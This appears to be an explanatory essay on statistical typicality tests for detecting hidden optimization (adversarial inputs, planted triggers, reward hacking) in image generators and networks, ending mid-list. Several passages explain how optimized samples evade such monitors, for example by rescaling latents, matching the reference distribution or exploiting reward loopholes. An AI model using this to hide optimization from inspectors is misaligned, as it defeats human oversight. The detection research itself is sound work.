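# Typicality tests as detectors of hidden optimization in AI systems

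## Typical samples and what optimization does to them

A typicality test is a statistical test of whether a sample looks like an ordinary draw from some distribution. People who work on AI safety care about such tests because they want to tell whether a sample was found by a search or drawn at random. The sample might be an image that an attacker adjusted until a classifier misclassified it, a prompt that triggers behaviour someone planted in a model during training, or an answer that a model learned to give because such answers earn a high reward. A search produced each of these, but whoever inspects the sample sees only the result.

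As a small version of the problem, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) how anyone could know that no mind wanted the exact random-looking string produced by 30 coin flips. If the coin is fair, the string's probability doesn't help, because all of the roughly one billion possible strings are equally likely. Even 30 heads in a row, which most people would find suspicious, is no less probable than any other string. A test based on probability can work only when the distribution favours some outcomes over others.

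### The typical set

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a chance of about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely, because each of the ten swaps from heads to tails divides the probability by nine. But there are about 17 trillion sequences with 90 heads and only one with 100, so exactly 90 heads comes up 13% of the time. A count between 84 and 96 comes up 97% of the time, though the sequences in that range are only about one in a trillion of all possible sequences.

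Information theory describes this with the negative logarithm of a sample's probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Less probable samples have more bits. The average over random draws is the distribution's entropy, which is 46.9 bits for 100 flips of this coin. The typical set contains the samples whose negative log-probability is close to the entropy. David MacKay's textbook chapter *The Source Coding Theorem* (2003) includes fifteen random 100-flip sequences from the same coin with heads and tails exchanged, and their values range from 37.3 to 65.9 bits. The most likely sequence has 15.2 bits, which makes it too probable to be typical.

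The reason is the law of large numbers. A head contributes 0.15 bits and a tail 3.32, so the total for a sequence is a sum of many small independent terms, and the average per flip settles down near 0.469 as the flips accumulate. The general result goes back to Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Pick two tolerances ε and δ, as small as you like. Once the length N is large enough, the possible sequences fall into a class with total probability below ε and a remainder in which every sequence has probability p satisfying

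|(1/N) log(1/p) − H| < δ,

where H is the entropy per symbol. This is the asymptotic equipartition property. Shannon drew the practical moral that one can mostly treat long sequences as though there were just 2 to the power HN of them, all equally probable.

MacKay warns that typical sequences have nearly equal probabilities only on a logarithmic scale. Of the fifteen draws, the most probable is nearly 400 million times as probable as the least. As N grows, the spread in total bits grows roughly as the square root of N, while the entropy grows in proportion to N, so the spread per symbol shrinks. A test must therefore account for the usual spread around the entropy as well as the entropy.

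### Long vectors have predictable lengths

Continuous distributions behave the same way, with a vector's coordinates taking the place of the coin flips. The important case for image generators is the standard Gaussian, in which every coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, turns a random vector of this kind, called the seed, into a picture. The seed has 16,384 coordinates. *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2023) points out that the lengths of such vectors cluster around 128, the square root of 16,384. The standard deviation of the length is about 0.71, so more than 99% of seeds have a length between 126 and 130.

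The probability density is nevertheless highest at the origin, where the length is zero. It falls with length r as exp(−r²/2), so it is more than 10³⁵⁰⁰ times higher at the origin than at length 128. But there is almost no volume near the origin. In d dimensions, the volume available at distance r grows as r to the power d − 1, here 16,383. Sample lengths follow the product of density and volume, which peaks sharply just below √d.

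*Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact mean and variance of the length of a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions. The mean is √2 · Γ((d+1)/2) / Γ(d/2), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The variance is d minus the square of that mean. For large d, the mean is almost exactly √(d − ½), so the variance is about one half whatever the dimension. The chance of a length more than t away from √d is at most 2·exp(−ct²) for some fixed constant c. The shell therefore keeps the same width as its radius grows, and a length test that is nearly useless in low dimensions can be very sensitive in high ones. The standard deviation is 18% of the mean length in 16 dimensions, 13% in 32, and about half a percent in 16,384.

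For the standard Gaussian in d dimensions, testing a vector's length is equivalent to testing whether it is in the typical set. The negative log-density of a vector x differs from the entropy by ½(‖x‖² − d), so x is typical when ‖x‖² is close to d (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*).

The definition uses the absolute value of that difference because a test that flagged only improbable samples would pass the all-heads sequence and the all-zero vector, which have the highest probability or density but which a random source almost never produces. A case study from Stan, a statistical-software project, describes the typical set as a central band of log density, so it excludes samples whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian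 centred on a plain grey image, where the grey image has the highest density but no draw resembles it. Their interest was practical because trained image models sometimes assign higher likelihood to images from a different distribution than to the images they were trained on.

An optimizer can push a vector out of the band on either side. If it keeps adding changes unrelated to the starting vector, the vector gets longer. If it strongly penalizes length, or directly rewards probable samples, the vector may end up too close to the centre.

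### Optimization pressure, in bits

Optimization pressure here means any selection or search that pushes a sample towards a high value of some score. Picking by hand counts, and so do repeated sampling, following a gradient and training a model. Yudkowsky proposed to measure the result by how small a target it hits. Rank all possible outcomes by the score, find what share of them do at least as well as the outcome in question, and take the base-2 logarithm of one over that share. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates this with an explicit default distribution in place of a bare count of outcomes:

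bits(x) = −log₂ P(score(X) ≥ score(x)), with X drawn from the default distribution.

Two bits of optimization means that chance alone would do this well one time in four. *How to measure optimisation power* quotes an example in which a one-in-a-million result comes to 19.9 bits. Drawing 1,000 seeds and keeping the best one by some score applies roughly 10 bits. If the biased coin is scored by the number of heads, all heads is worth 15.2 bits, and 90 or more heads is worth less than one bit.

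It would be convenient if more bits always meant a less typical sample. With the coin they do, at least at the top of the scale, because the score and the probability rise together. The Gaussian shows how they can come apart. A Gaussian vector's direction is independent of its length, so if the score depends only on direction, the best of 1,000 seeds has exactly the same distribution of lengths as a seed nobody selected. The 10 bits are there, and a length test cannot see them. (What any test could see is a question for theory.)

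Meral and colleagues took pairs of encoded images from the same class and swapped either the lengths or the directions of their latent vectors before decoding. Swapping lengths left the picture close to the original, while swapping directions changed it almost as much as replacing the vectors altogether. These were short vectors from encoded images, so the finding may not carry over to noise seeds. But it suggests that optimizing for a particular picture could achieve much of its effect by changing the vector's direction, which a length test ignores.

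*How to measure optimisation power* objects that this measure expresses, in bits, how hard a result would be to find by chance, not how good it is. A solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find and only slightly better. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post separates "power", what a process achieves, from "effort" or "pressure", how much work the search takes. This distinction is useful, although usage varies. A gradient method may find in a few hundred steps a result that blind sampling would not find in the age of the universe, so the number of steps is a poor guide to the number of bits.

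The objection most relevant to testing is that finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem, as one reader argues in the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Whether a taco in the desert is a remarkable achievement depends on how often tacos turn up there anyway. A typicality test depends on its default distribution in the same way, so we should ask where that distribution comes from.

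### Four places to look

The reference distribution is the distribution a sample would have if nothing had optimized it. The test's null hypothesis, the assumption it can reject, is that the sample came from this distribution. An inspector can look for optimization in a system's inputs, in a generator's latents (the random vectors it turns into images or other samples), in a network's activations (the values it computes at some layer) or in its outputs. Inspectors know the reference distribution much better for some of these than for others.

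Latents are the easiest case to test because the designers of the generator chose their distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, so the reference is exact and the test has no model error. This is true of seeds drawn from the noise source but may not hold for latents encoded from real images. Meral and colleagues measured three image encoders, after each one's standard preprocessing, and found average latent lengths at 94%, 95% and 35% of the Gaussian value √d. Ordinary images from the third encoder would look highly abnormal against the Gaussian reference.

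Inputs are close to the opposite extreme, because nobody can write down the distribution of what people type into a chatbot. ARC, a research group that tries to estimate how often AI systems will behave unacceptably, says in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that such real-world distributions are often defined only implicitly, through a large number of points. The reference for inputs is therefore only sampled. One can fit a generative model to the samples and test against that, as Nalisnick and colleagues do with images, but the reference is then learned, and errors in the fitted model become errors in the test.

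The distribution of a network's activations depends on the distribution of its inputs. To get a reference, one runs the network on ordinary inputs and records the activation vectors at the chosen layer. These vectors are a sample from the reference distribution, and the summary fitted to them, often just a mean and a covariance, is a learned approximation of it.

For a model's outputs, how precisely the reference distribution is known depends on the question being asked. A language model computes a probability for every next token (a word or piece of a word), and the product of these is the probability of the whole text. For text that a given model generated by plain sampling, the reference is therefore exact, and anyone with access to the model can evaluate it. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) generalizes the equipartition property to this setting. It uses the model's own token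 distributions to define a typical set for long texts in terms of perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the text well. If the suspicion is that training itself did the optimizing, the model's current distribution can't serve as the reference, which has to come from somewhere else, such as an earlier version of the model or a body of human writing. An earlier version still gives exact probabilities, if someone kept it, while human writing gives only samples.

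### The parts of a test

Every test needs a statistic, a number computed from the sample, and a threshold beyond which it flags the sample. The test of Nalisnick and colleagues shows how to get both when no formula exists. Their statistic is the absolute difference between the average negative log-probability of a batch of M samples and the model's entropy. They estimate the entropy by averaging over the training data, which worked much better in their preliminary experiments than averaging over samples from the model. To set the threshold, they take ordinary data that the model never saw in training, draw many batches of size M from it with replacement, and compute the statistic for each batch. The threshold is the value that 99% of these batches stay under.

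That choice sets the false-alarm rate, the share of unoptimized samples that the test flags, at about 1%. The detection rate is the share of optimized samples that the test flags. It means little without the false-alarm rate, because a test that flags every sample has a detection rate of 100%.

Many studies instead report a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random optimized sample scores as more anomalous than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it useful for comparing tests, but it can hide poor detection at low false-alarm rates. Suppose ordinary scores follow a bell curve and optimized scores follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations. The AUROC is then 0.92, but the test catches only 37% of optimized samples at a false-alarm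 rate of 1%, and only 14% at 0.1%.

Testing samples in batches can make detection much more likely. If optimization shifts the statistic by half a standard deviation, a two-sided test with a 1% false-alarm rate catches about 2% of single samples. Averaging the statistic over 100 samples that all have the same shift reduces the random variation tenfold, so the same test catches about 99% of the batches. However, a batch test gives one result for the whole group and doesn't identify which samples were shifted. If only one of the 100 had the shift, the average would barely move. Samples that are too probable can also cancel out samples that are too improbable.

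For activations, a common statistic is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

μ is the mean of the reference vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction and how the coordinates vary together. D measures distance from the mean in units of the reference set's spread. A displacement of 5 counts as 0.5 along a direction where the reference vectors have a standard deviation of 10, and as 5 along one where they have a standard deviation of 1. When the mean is zero and Σ is the identity matrix, D is the length of the vector, so the length test on Gaussian seeds is a special case. As with length, a distance can be atypically small as well as atypically large. If the reference is Gaussian in d dimensions, D² averages d, so a vector exactly at the mean, with D = 0, is about as atypical as a vector can be, and a detector that flags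 only large distances will miss it. The formula needs more reference vectors than dimensions, or some simplifying assumption about Σ, because otherwise the estimated Σ has no inverse.

A flag shows that a sample differs from the reference, and optimization is one of several possible causes. Averaging two Stable Diffusion seeds, as someone might to blend two images, gives a midpoint with a length of about 90.5, which is 53 standard deviations too short even though no optimization was involved. A test on inputs can flag an ordinary user who writes in a language missing from the reference data. Flags can also come from a poorly fitted model of the reference, or from chance at whatever false-alarm rate the designer accepted.

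A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a related objection to reasoning from improbability alone. If any optimizer that might be present would apply at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though a result that good occurs by chance only once in 1,024 tries. A typicality test has the same limitation. Its threshold is set using only ordinary samples, but how much a flag should raise suspicion also depends on what optimized samples look like and how common they are.

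## What theory says such tests can detect

Suppose someone draws 16 random samples and keeps the one with the highest score. The kept sample can belong to a given set of outcomes only if at least one of the 16 draws does. If a single draw lands in that set with probability p, the probability that at least one of the 16 does is at most 16p. Picking the best of N random samples therefore makes no outcome or set of outcomes more than N times as likely as in a single draw. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution for the case where no two outcomes have the same score. Let F be the chance that a random draw scores no higher than outcome y, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N sampling then produces y with probability Fᴺ − (F⁻)ᴺ. This is at most N(F − F⁻), or N times the original probability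 of y.

The same argument limits every test. A test flags some set of outcomes, and its false-alarm rate a is the probability of that set under the reference distribution. Selection can raise that probability to at most N·a, so the detection rate is at most N·a. For N = 16 and a = 1%, this limit is 16%. The exact maximum is 1 − 0.99¹⁶ = 14.9%, which a test reaches by flagging every sample whose score is in the top 1% of the reference distribution. A test whose statistic is independent of the score flags only 1% of the selected samples. If the statistic and the score are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.1, a two-sided test still flags only about 1.1%.

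AUROC makes these tests look much better than they are at low false-alarm rates. Beirami and colleagues prove that a best-of-N sample outscores a fresh random sample at most N/(N+1) of the time, so for N = 16 a test based on the score has an AUROC of up to 0.94. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the same test catches only 15% of selected samples. To catch 95% of them, it must also flag 17% of ordinary samples. Even the best test can catch 90% at a 1% false-alarm rate only if each selected sample was chosen from at least 230 draws. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, that rises to about 2,300.

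A search that applies b bits of optimization keeps only samples scoring in the top 2⁻ᵇ, so it can multiply the probability of any set of samples by at most 2ᵇ. This makes a few bits of optimization nearly undetectable from a single sample, whatever the test. The N-fold limit applies only when the search chooses among random draws. A gradient method can construct a vector that no feasible number of draws would produce, and a well-chosen test may then detect it every time.

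### How batches accumulate evidence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence of selection an average selected sample carries. For each outcome, take the logarithm of its probability after selection divided by its probability before, and average this over the selected samples. For best-of-N sampling the usual formula is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

with natural logarithms. For N = 16 this is 1.84 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), or 2.65 bits. The N-fold ceiling would allow 4 bits, but only the very highest-scoring outcomes reach it.

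Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which several papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound and can be far above the true divergence. If a model has only two equally likely answers and one scores higher, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the searcher draws, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. The formula is accurate when no single outcome is likely enough to turn up repeatedly among the N draws, as is usual for long texts. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extends the bound to continuous outputs.

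Mroueh also bounds how much any optimizer can raise the average score for a given KL divergence. If the scores of unoptimized samples have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, optimization can raise the average by at most σ√(2·KL). Raising it by one standard deviation therefore requires a divergence of at least half a nat per sample, and raising it by two requires at least 2 nats. A large gain must therefore leave evidence, at least for an inspector who can compute the score. If high scores are more common than a bell curve allows, the same gain can require less divergence.

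In a batch of independent samples the evidence adds up. If all of them are best-of-16 selections by the same known score, the best possible test at a 1% false-alarm rate catches 15% of single samples, 69% of pairs and 97% of triples. In the long run, for a fixed detection rate, each further sample divides the lowest achievable false-alarm rate by about e to the power KL, here 6.3. (This is Stein's lemma, a standard result in hypothesis testing.)

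These figures depend on using the right statistic. With the statistic that had a correlation of 0.1 with the score, the inspector needs a batch of nearly 500 samples to reach a 90% detection rate. With a statistic independent of the score, the detection rate stays at 1% at any batch size. In practice the inspector often doesn't know the score, which seems to me a much bigger obstacle than the N-fold ceiling.

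### What a length test misses

The length of a latent is a poor statistic for detecting a push in a single direction. Suppose a Stable Diffusion seed, which has d = 16,384 coordinates, is moved t = 10 standard deviations along some fixed direction. This adds t² to the expected squared length, so the expected length grows by about t²/(2√d) = 100/256, or 0.39. That is only about 0.55 times the length's usual standard deviation of 0.71.

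An inspector who knew the direction would need almost no statistics to detect a move of 10 standard deviations along it. A random seed reaches that far along a given direction with a probability of about 8 in 10²⁴, which corresponds to 77 bits of optimization. The seed's length hides such a move because it combines the one unusual coordinate with the random variation of 16,383 ordinary ones. The move would have to be about 23 standard deviations, or nearly 400 bits, to shift the expected length by three standard deviations, a common threshold for an alarm.

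An optimizer can remove even this trace by rescaling the moved vector to its usual length. After a 10-standard-deviation move, the rescaling reduces the gain by only about 0.3%.

Batches help more if the inspector combines the vectors before measuring their length. Suppose ten seeds all have the same 10-standard-deviation push. The average of their ten lengths is about 1.7 standard deviations too high, which is unremarkable. Adding the ten vectors and dividing by √10 gives a single vector that would be standard Gaussian if nothing had optimized the seeds. The random parts partly cancel in the sum while the common push accumulates, so the combined vector's length is about 5.4 standard deviations too high. The inspector has to suspect that the seeds share a direction but doesn't have to know which one.

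### A universal test that nobody can run

Each of these tests looks for one kind of irregularity. Algorithmic information theory has a test that covers all of them at once, at least up to a constant. It compares two descriptions of the sample. One is the code length under the reference distribution P, which is the negative log-probability −log₂ P(x). The other is the Kolmogorov complexity K(x|P), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x when given P. The difference is the randomness deficiency, which Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, write as

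d(x|P) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x|P).

An output's deficiency is the number of bits by which its shortest description is shorter than the one the distribution P provides. An ordinary draw from P has a deficiency near zero, and the probability that a draw has a deficiency above c bits is at most 2⁻ᶜ. An inspector who could compute the deficiency could therefore bound the false-alarm rate without any calibration data.

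The coin that lands heads 90% of the time shows how this relates to the typical set. Take a sequence of 100 flips with 30 tails in no particular order. Its code length under the reference is 110.3 bits. A shorter description gives the number of tails, which takes 6.7 bits, and then identifies the sequence among those with 30 tails, which takes 84.6. This saves 19 bits, so the deficiency is at least about 19, minus a constant for the decoding program. An entropy-based typicality test would also flag the sequence.

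A sequence in which every tenth flip is tails and the others are heads has exactly the expected number of tails, so it is in the middle of the typical set and passes a test based on log-probability. But its randomness deficiency is large, because a very short program can print it.

The same reasoning works for any regularity that a program can check. Suppose a computable test flags a set of outcomes with total probability 2⁻ᶜ. One can describe a flagged sample by giving the test's program and then locating the sample within the flagged set, which takes c bits fewer than locating it among all outcomes. So the deficiency is at least c minus the length of the test's program. Vereshchagin and Shen prove more generally that randomness deficiency is the largest, up to an additive constant, of all tests that a program can approximate from below and that satisfy the same kind of false-alarm guarantee.

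No program can compute the deficiency in general, because it depends on K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. A search can run more and more candidate programs, but a shorter one may still be running, and no general method can determine whether it will ever stop and print x. As the search continues, the best known value of K(x) can only fall, so the best known deficiency can only rise. Finding a short description therefore gives strong evidence against the reference distribution, but failing to find one doesn't show that the sample is typical. K(x) also depends, up to an additive constant, on the choice of programming language, which makes the deficiency of a short sample rather arbitrary.

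If a real lossless compressor encodes x in L(x) bits, and no codeword is the beginning of another, then −log₂ P(x) − L(x) has the same false-alarm guarantee as the true deficiency. A sample drawn from the reference has less than a one-in-a-million chance of compressing to at least 20 bits below its code length under the reference. The detection rate is lower, however, because a compressor shortens only the patterns it was built to exploit. A file compressor would shorten a repeated phrase but not the binary digits of π.

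Nalisnick and colleagues discuss a similar test by Sabeti and Høst-Madsen, which flags data that can be encoded in fewer bits than expected under the generative model. They object that the test relies on strong assumptions about the model's form and would need drastic approximations to work with deep networks. Ciphers are a more basic obstacle. A stream cipher expands a key of a few hundred bits into a stream of any length, so a long stream has a very large deficiency, but cryptographers design ciphers so that no feasible computation can find the pattern.

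### From compressibility to optimization

Using this test to detect optimization requires connecting the deficiency to a score. If a sample has b bits of optimization, the samples that score at least as well form a set with probability 2⁻ᵇ, and locating the sample within that set takes b fewer bits. The description must also include the score, so the deficiency is at least b, minus the length of the shortest program for the score, minus a few bits to state b.

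This gives an answer to Yudkowsky's question about whether some mind wanted the exact random-looking string from 30 coin flips. Every string is the best possible one under some score, such as one that gives 1 to that string and 0 to all others. But for a random string, describing that score takes about as many bits as writing down the string, so subtracting the length of the description from the apparent optimization leaves nothing. Thirty heads in a row are different because "as many heads as possible" is a short description. In Bayesian terms, the hypothesis that something aimed for exactly the random string explains it perfectly, but the hypothesis's low prior cancels that advantage.

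One argument is that real optimizers tend to have compressible goals, because an optimizer that is part of the system it acts on has to store its goal in less space than a full description of the system's state would need. I find this plausible for a thermostat, but less helpful for a language model trained against a reward model with billions of parameters. The goal may be compressible compared with the world and still be far longer than any single answer the inspector wants to check. If the inspector has the reward model, this isn't a problem, because the shortest program can use the reward model without including its description. Otherwise, choosing from 1,000 seeds gains roughly 10 bits, which is fewer than it takes to describe almost any interesting score.

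### What has to be assumed

The sequence with a tail at every tenth flip illustrates a limitation that Nalisnick and colleagues state for their test. As the batch grows, the test becomes certain to reject a wrong distribution, unless that distribution's typical set lies inside the reference's. They consider this limitation acceptable for a test that makes no assumptions about the alternative. They add that a reference with higher entropy has a larger typical set, which leaves more room for another distribution to go undetected.

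*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that, except in degenerate cases, any test based on a fixed statistic of a single sample does no better than chance against some alternative distribution. A statistic reduces a sample to one number, and many different samples share the same number. One can therefore build an alternative in which the statistic has the same distribution as under the reference, but the samples that produce it differ. The test's detection rate against that alternative equals its false-alarm rate, even if the inspector knows the reference perfectly.

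They illustrate this with a two-dimensional Gaussian. If you move each random point to the diagonal while keeping its distance from the origin, the points form a line, which is clearly not a Gaussian cloud. But the distribution of log-densities is unchanged, so both the likelihood test and the typicality test do no better than guessing.

Under the theorem, every test has some alternative it can't detect, but another test might be able to detect that same alternative. For example, checking whether the two coordinates are equal would immediately expose the points on the diagonal. I therefore take the result to mean that one must specify what kind of optimization one is looking for, as Zhang and colleagues also conclude.

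They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose each of many coordinates equals 1 with probability 75%. The all-ones vector, like the all-heads sequence, is too probable to be typical. If we replace one vector in the typical set that has 75% ones with the all-ones vector, the new set has the same size and a slightly higher total probability, so smallness and high probability can't be the reason to prefer the original. This seems right as far as it goes. But if one suspects an optimizer that rewards probable samples, that assumption about the alternative gives a good reason to flag the all-ones vector and not the vector it replaced, because the all-ones vector is exactly what such an optimizer would produce.

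Zhang and colleagues also doubt that typicality explains why image models give high likelihood to foreign images. They blame errors in the fitted models and show that a small error is enough. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million outcomes, and a model spreads 1% of its probability evenly over 10,000 outcomes that never occur. Each impossible outcome is then more probable under the model than any real one, yet the model's average log-likelihood on real data is only 0.01 nats worse. A model can therefore have an excellent average log-likelihood and still be useless as a reference where a test needs it.

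### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect model isn't enough to guarantee detection when the data are continuous. A density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the coordinates, so stretching or squeezing a region changes its density without changing the underlying events. For a wide class of distributions, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density uniform on a unit cube. Every point then has a log-density of zero, which equals the average, so every point passes the typicality test.

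Le Lan and Dinh also prove that a change of coordinates can swap a typical point with an atypical one while keeping the overall distribution, for instance a standard Gaussian, exactly the same. So training a network to map data to a Gaussian and then testing for typicality there doesn't help unless one has a reason to trust that particular mapping.

The paper's argument rests on the principle that whether a data point counts as an anomaly should not depend on how the data are represented. According to appliedAI TransferLab, an earlier submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR failed mainly because the reviewers disagreed with this principle. For the latents of an image generator, I'd side with the reviewers, since the designers chose the coordinates together with the noise distribution and don't have to justify them as a description of nature. The paper's objection has more force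 for network activations. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't change if one rotates, stretches or shifts the activation space, but it does change under a nonlinear transformation, and the raw activations may not be the right scale for measuring surprise.

A ratio of two densities avoids the difficulty because the stretching changes both by the same factor, which cancels out. The N-fold ceiling and the KL divergence both concern such ratios, so they hold in any coordinate system. But a ratio needs a second distribution, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that this means guessing explicitly what anomalies look like. Zhang and colleagues reach the same requirement by a different argument, but the two papers disagree about images. Zhang and colleagues assume that the distributions of animal photographs and house-number photographs don't overlap, so a perfect density model would separate them. Le Lan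 and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the pixels makes the two distributions overlap everywhere.

### When the distributions coincide

If the optimized samples have exactly the reference distribution, every test's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, and larger batches don't help. This can be arranged deliberately, as some schemes for hiding messages in image latents aim to do, but it can also happen just because the inspector doesn't know what was optimized. Suppose a searcher picks a secret direction at random, draws 1,000 seeds and keeps the one closest to that direction. For an inspector who doesn't know the direction, the kept seed has exactly the same distribution as an unselected one, so no test of that seed alone can detect the selection better than chance.

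If the searcher reuses the same direction, the kept seeds lean very slightly the same way. An inspector who adds the vectors as before would need about 50 of them to expect a result three standard deviations from normal.

### Harmful inputs that are themselves typical

An attacker may be able to fool a classifier without using an unusual input. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied such examples on artificial data whose distribution they knew exactly. Each input was a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network had to classify which sphere the point was on.

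"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres. The network made no mistakes on 20 million fresh points, but a gradient search still found some. The search rescaled the vector after every step to keep it on its sphere, so every adversarial input had exactly the right length. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

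The explanation is that in high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. If a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong, the errors are as far as possible from everything else when they form a cap around one pole. But in many dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator, so it is close to most points. Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance to the nearest error is at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the accuracy, n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. In 500 dimensions, this expression is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and only 0.23 for one error in ten million. The networks they trained came close to the bound.

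They infer that, on such data, "there is no hope of finding some identifying characteristic" of an adversarial example. This holds for the comparison they have in mind, between errors that an attacker finds and errors that occur by themselves, because nearly all errors are close to some correctly classified point. Some tests could still distinguish adversarial inputs from ordinary ones. For example, a test that flagged exactly the network's errors would catch all of them and almost never raise a false alarm. Building it would require knowing where the network is wrong, and a theorem about image classifiers links detecting attacks to resisting them. Tests of length or density don't measure where the network is wrong.

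Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, prove related results without assuming that the classifier makes any particular number of errors. Consider a class whose inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere, and a classifier that assigns at most half of the sphere to this class. A random input from the class is then either misclassified already or within distance ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

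1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

In 16,384 dimensions with ε = 0.03, the guarantee is more than 99.9%. If a class is concentrated in a small part of the sphere, the subtracted term is multiplied by the ratio of the class's highest density to the uniform density, and the guarantee can disappear.

Real images are concentrated in this way, so it is hard to say how much the theorems explain. Shafahi and colleagues show that enlarging handwritten digits, by turning every pixel into a block of identical pixels, raises the dimension without making the fundamental limit any worse relative to the size of the image. They also found that colour photographs were far easier to attack than enlarged digits of about the same dimension, which they attribute to the photographs' greater complexity.

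Gilmer and colleagues found a large gap on digits too. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59, while an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So the geometry of the data would allow much more robust classifiers than the one they trained. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gives a robust classifier even on the concentric spheres. It links points closer than a threshold, which connects the inner sphere and leaves the points of the outer one isolated, and it fails only on an exponentially small fraction of both. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, the sphere bound is a warning about geometry and probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

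Shafahi and colleagues mention one way around their theorems that amounts to a typicality test. The theorems assume that the classifier labels every possible input. If it can answer "don't know", the labelled region can be very small, and attacks that would have to leave that region no longer produce a wrong label. The attacker can still make the system less useful by pushing ordinary inputs into the "don't know" region. A "don't know" rule based on length would not have stopped the attack on the spheres, because that attack never changed an input's length.

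## Experiments on generator latents

Gilmer and colleagues used concentric spheres to study attacks against an exactly known distribution, but classifying spheres is an artificial task. Image generators offer the same advantage in systems that people use. A diffusion model, the most common kind, starts from a Gaussian seed and removes noise step by step until a picture remains. An inspector who can see the seed knows exactly what distribution ordinary seeds come from, and can measure a test's false-alarm rate by drawing a million of them and counting how many the test flags. Because the reference distribution is exact, if the test misses an optimized seed, either the statistic was a poor choice or the search left too little evidence for any test.

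### Searching for better noise

For a fixed prompt, the noise alone determines the picture, so one can improve the picture by changing the noise without changing the model. The simplest way is to draw many seeds and keep the one that gives the best picture. A gradient search is much stronger. It generates a picture, scores it with a reward function, and propagates the score back through the denoising steps to compute how each coordinate of the noise affected the score. It then moves the noise slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats.

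Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, studied this search on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Some sampling methods use only the starting noise, while others add fresh noise at every denoising step. Tang and colleagues optimized both the starting noise and the added noise, which together have more than 800,000 coordinates over 50 steps. This gave finer control over the picture, and the reward rose faster than when they optimized the starting noise alone.

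Ordinary pictures had an average Aesthetic Score (a network's prediction of how people would rate a picture's looks) of 5.37. A few minutes of gradient search per picture raised this to 8.59, while drawing random seeds for ten minutes and keeping the best reached only 6.53. At two seconds per picture, ten minutes yields about 300 pictures, so keeping the best applies roughly 8 bits of optimization, a limit that gradient search does not have. Optimization of 8 bits can hardly be detected in a single sample.

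In image generation, reward hacking means getting a high reward score without the quality that the score was meant to measure. Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In one, the reward function has a loophole, and the optimized samples remain barely distinguishable from the model's ordinary output. In the other, the samples leave the distribution that the model learned.

They demonstrate the second kind with a small diffusion model that produces points on a ring with a radius between 0.8 and 1.2. When the reward favoured points near (1.4, 1.4), well outside the ring, 1,000 gradient steps moved every sample out of the distribution. In their account, the network learned to denoise ordinary Gaussian noise and makes large errors on noise that it would almost never have met in training. If so, a test on the noise can warn of strange pictures, but it is much less useful against a loophole that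 can be exploited with ordinary-looking samples.

### From noise to a probability

To measure how far the noise has strayed, Tang and colleagues compute an indicator, P(z), in five steps:

1. Cut the noise vector z into m short subvectors with k coordinates each. The default is k = 2.
2. Average the subvectors and take the length of the result, M₁. For ordinary noise it is close to zero.
3. Multiply each subvector by its own transpose, average the resulting k × k matrices and subtract the identity matrix. The size of what remains is M₂. It is also close to zero for ordinary noise, because the coordinates have variance 1 and are uncorrelated.
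4. Convert each number into an upper bound on the probability that Gaussian noise would stray this far:
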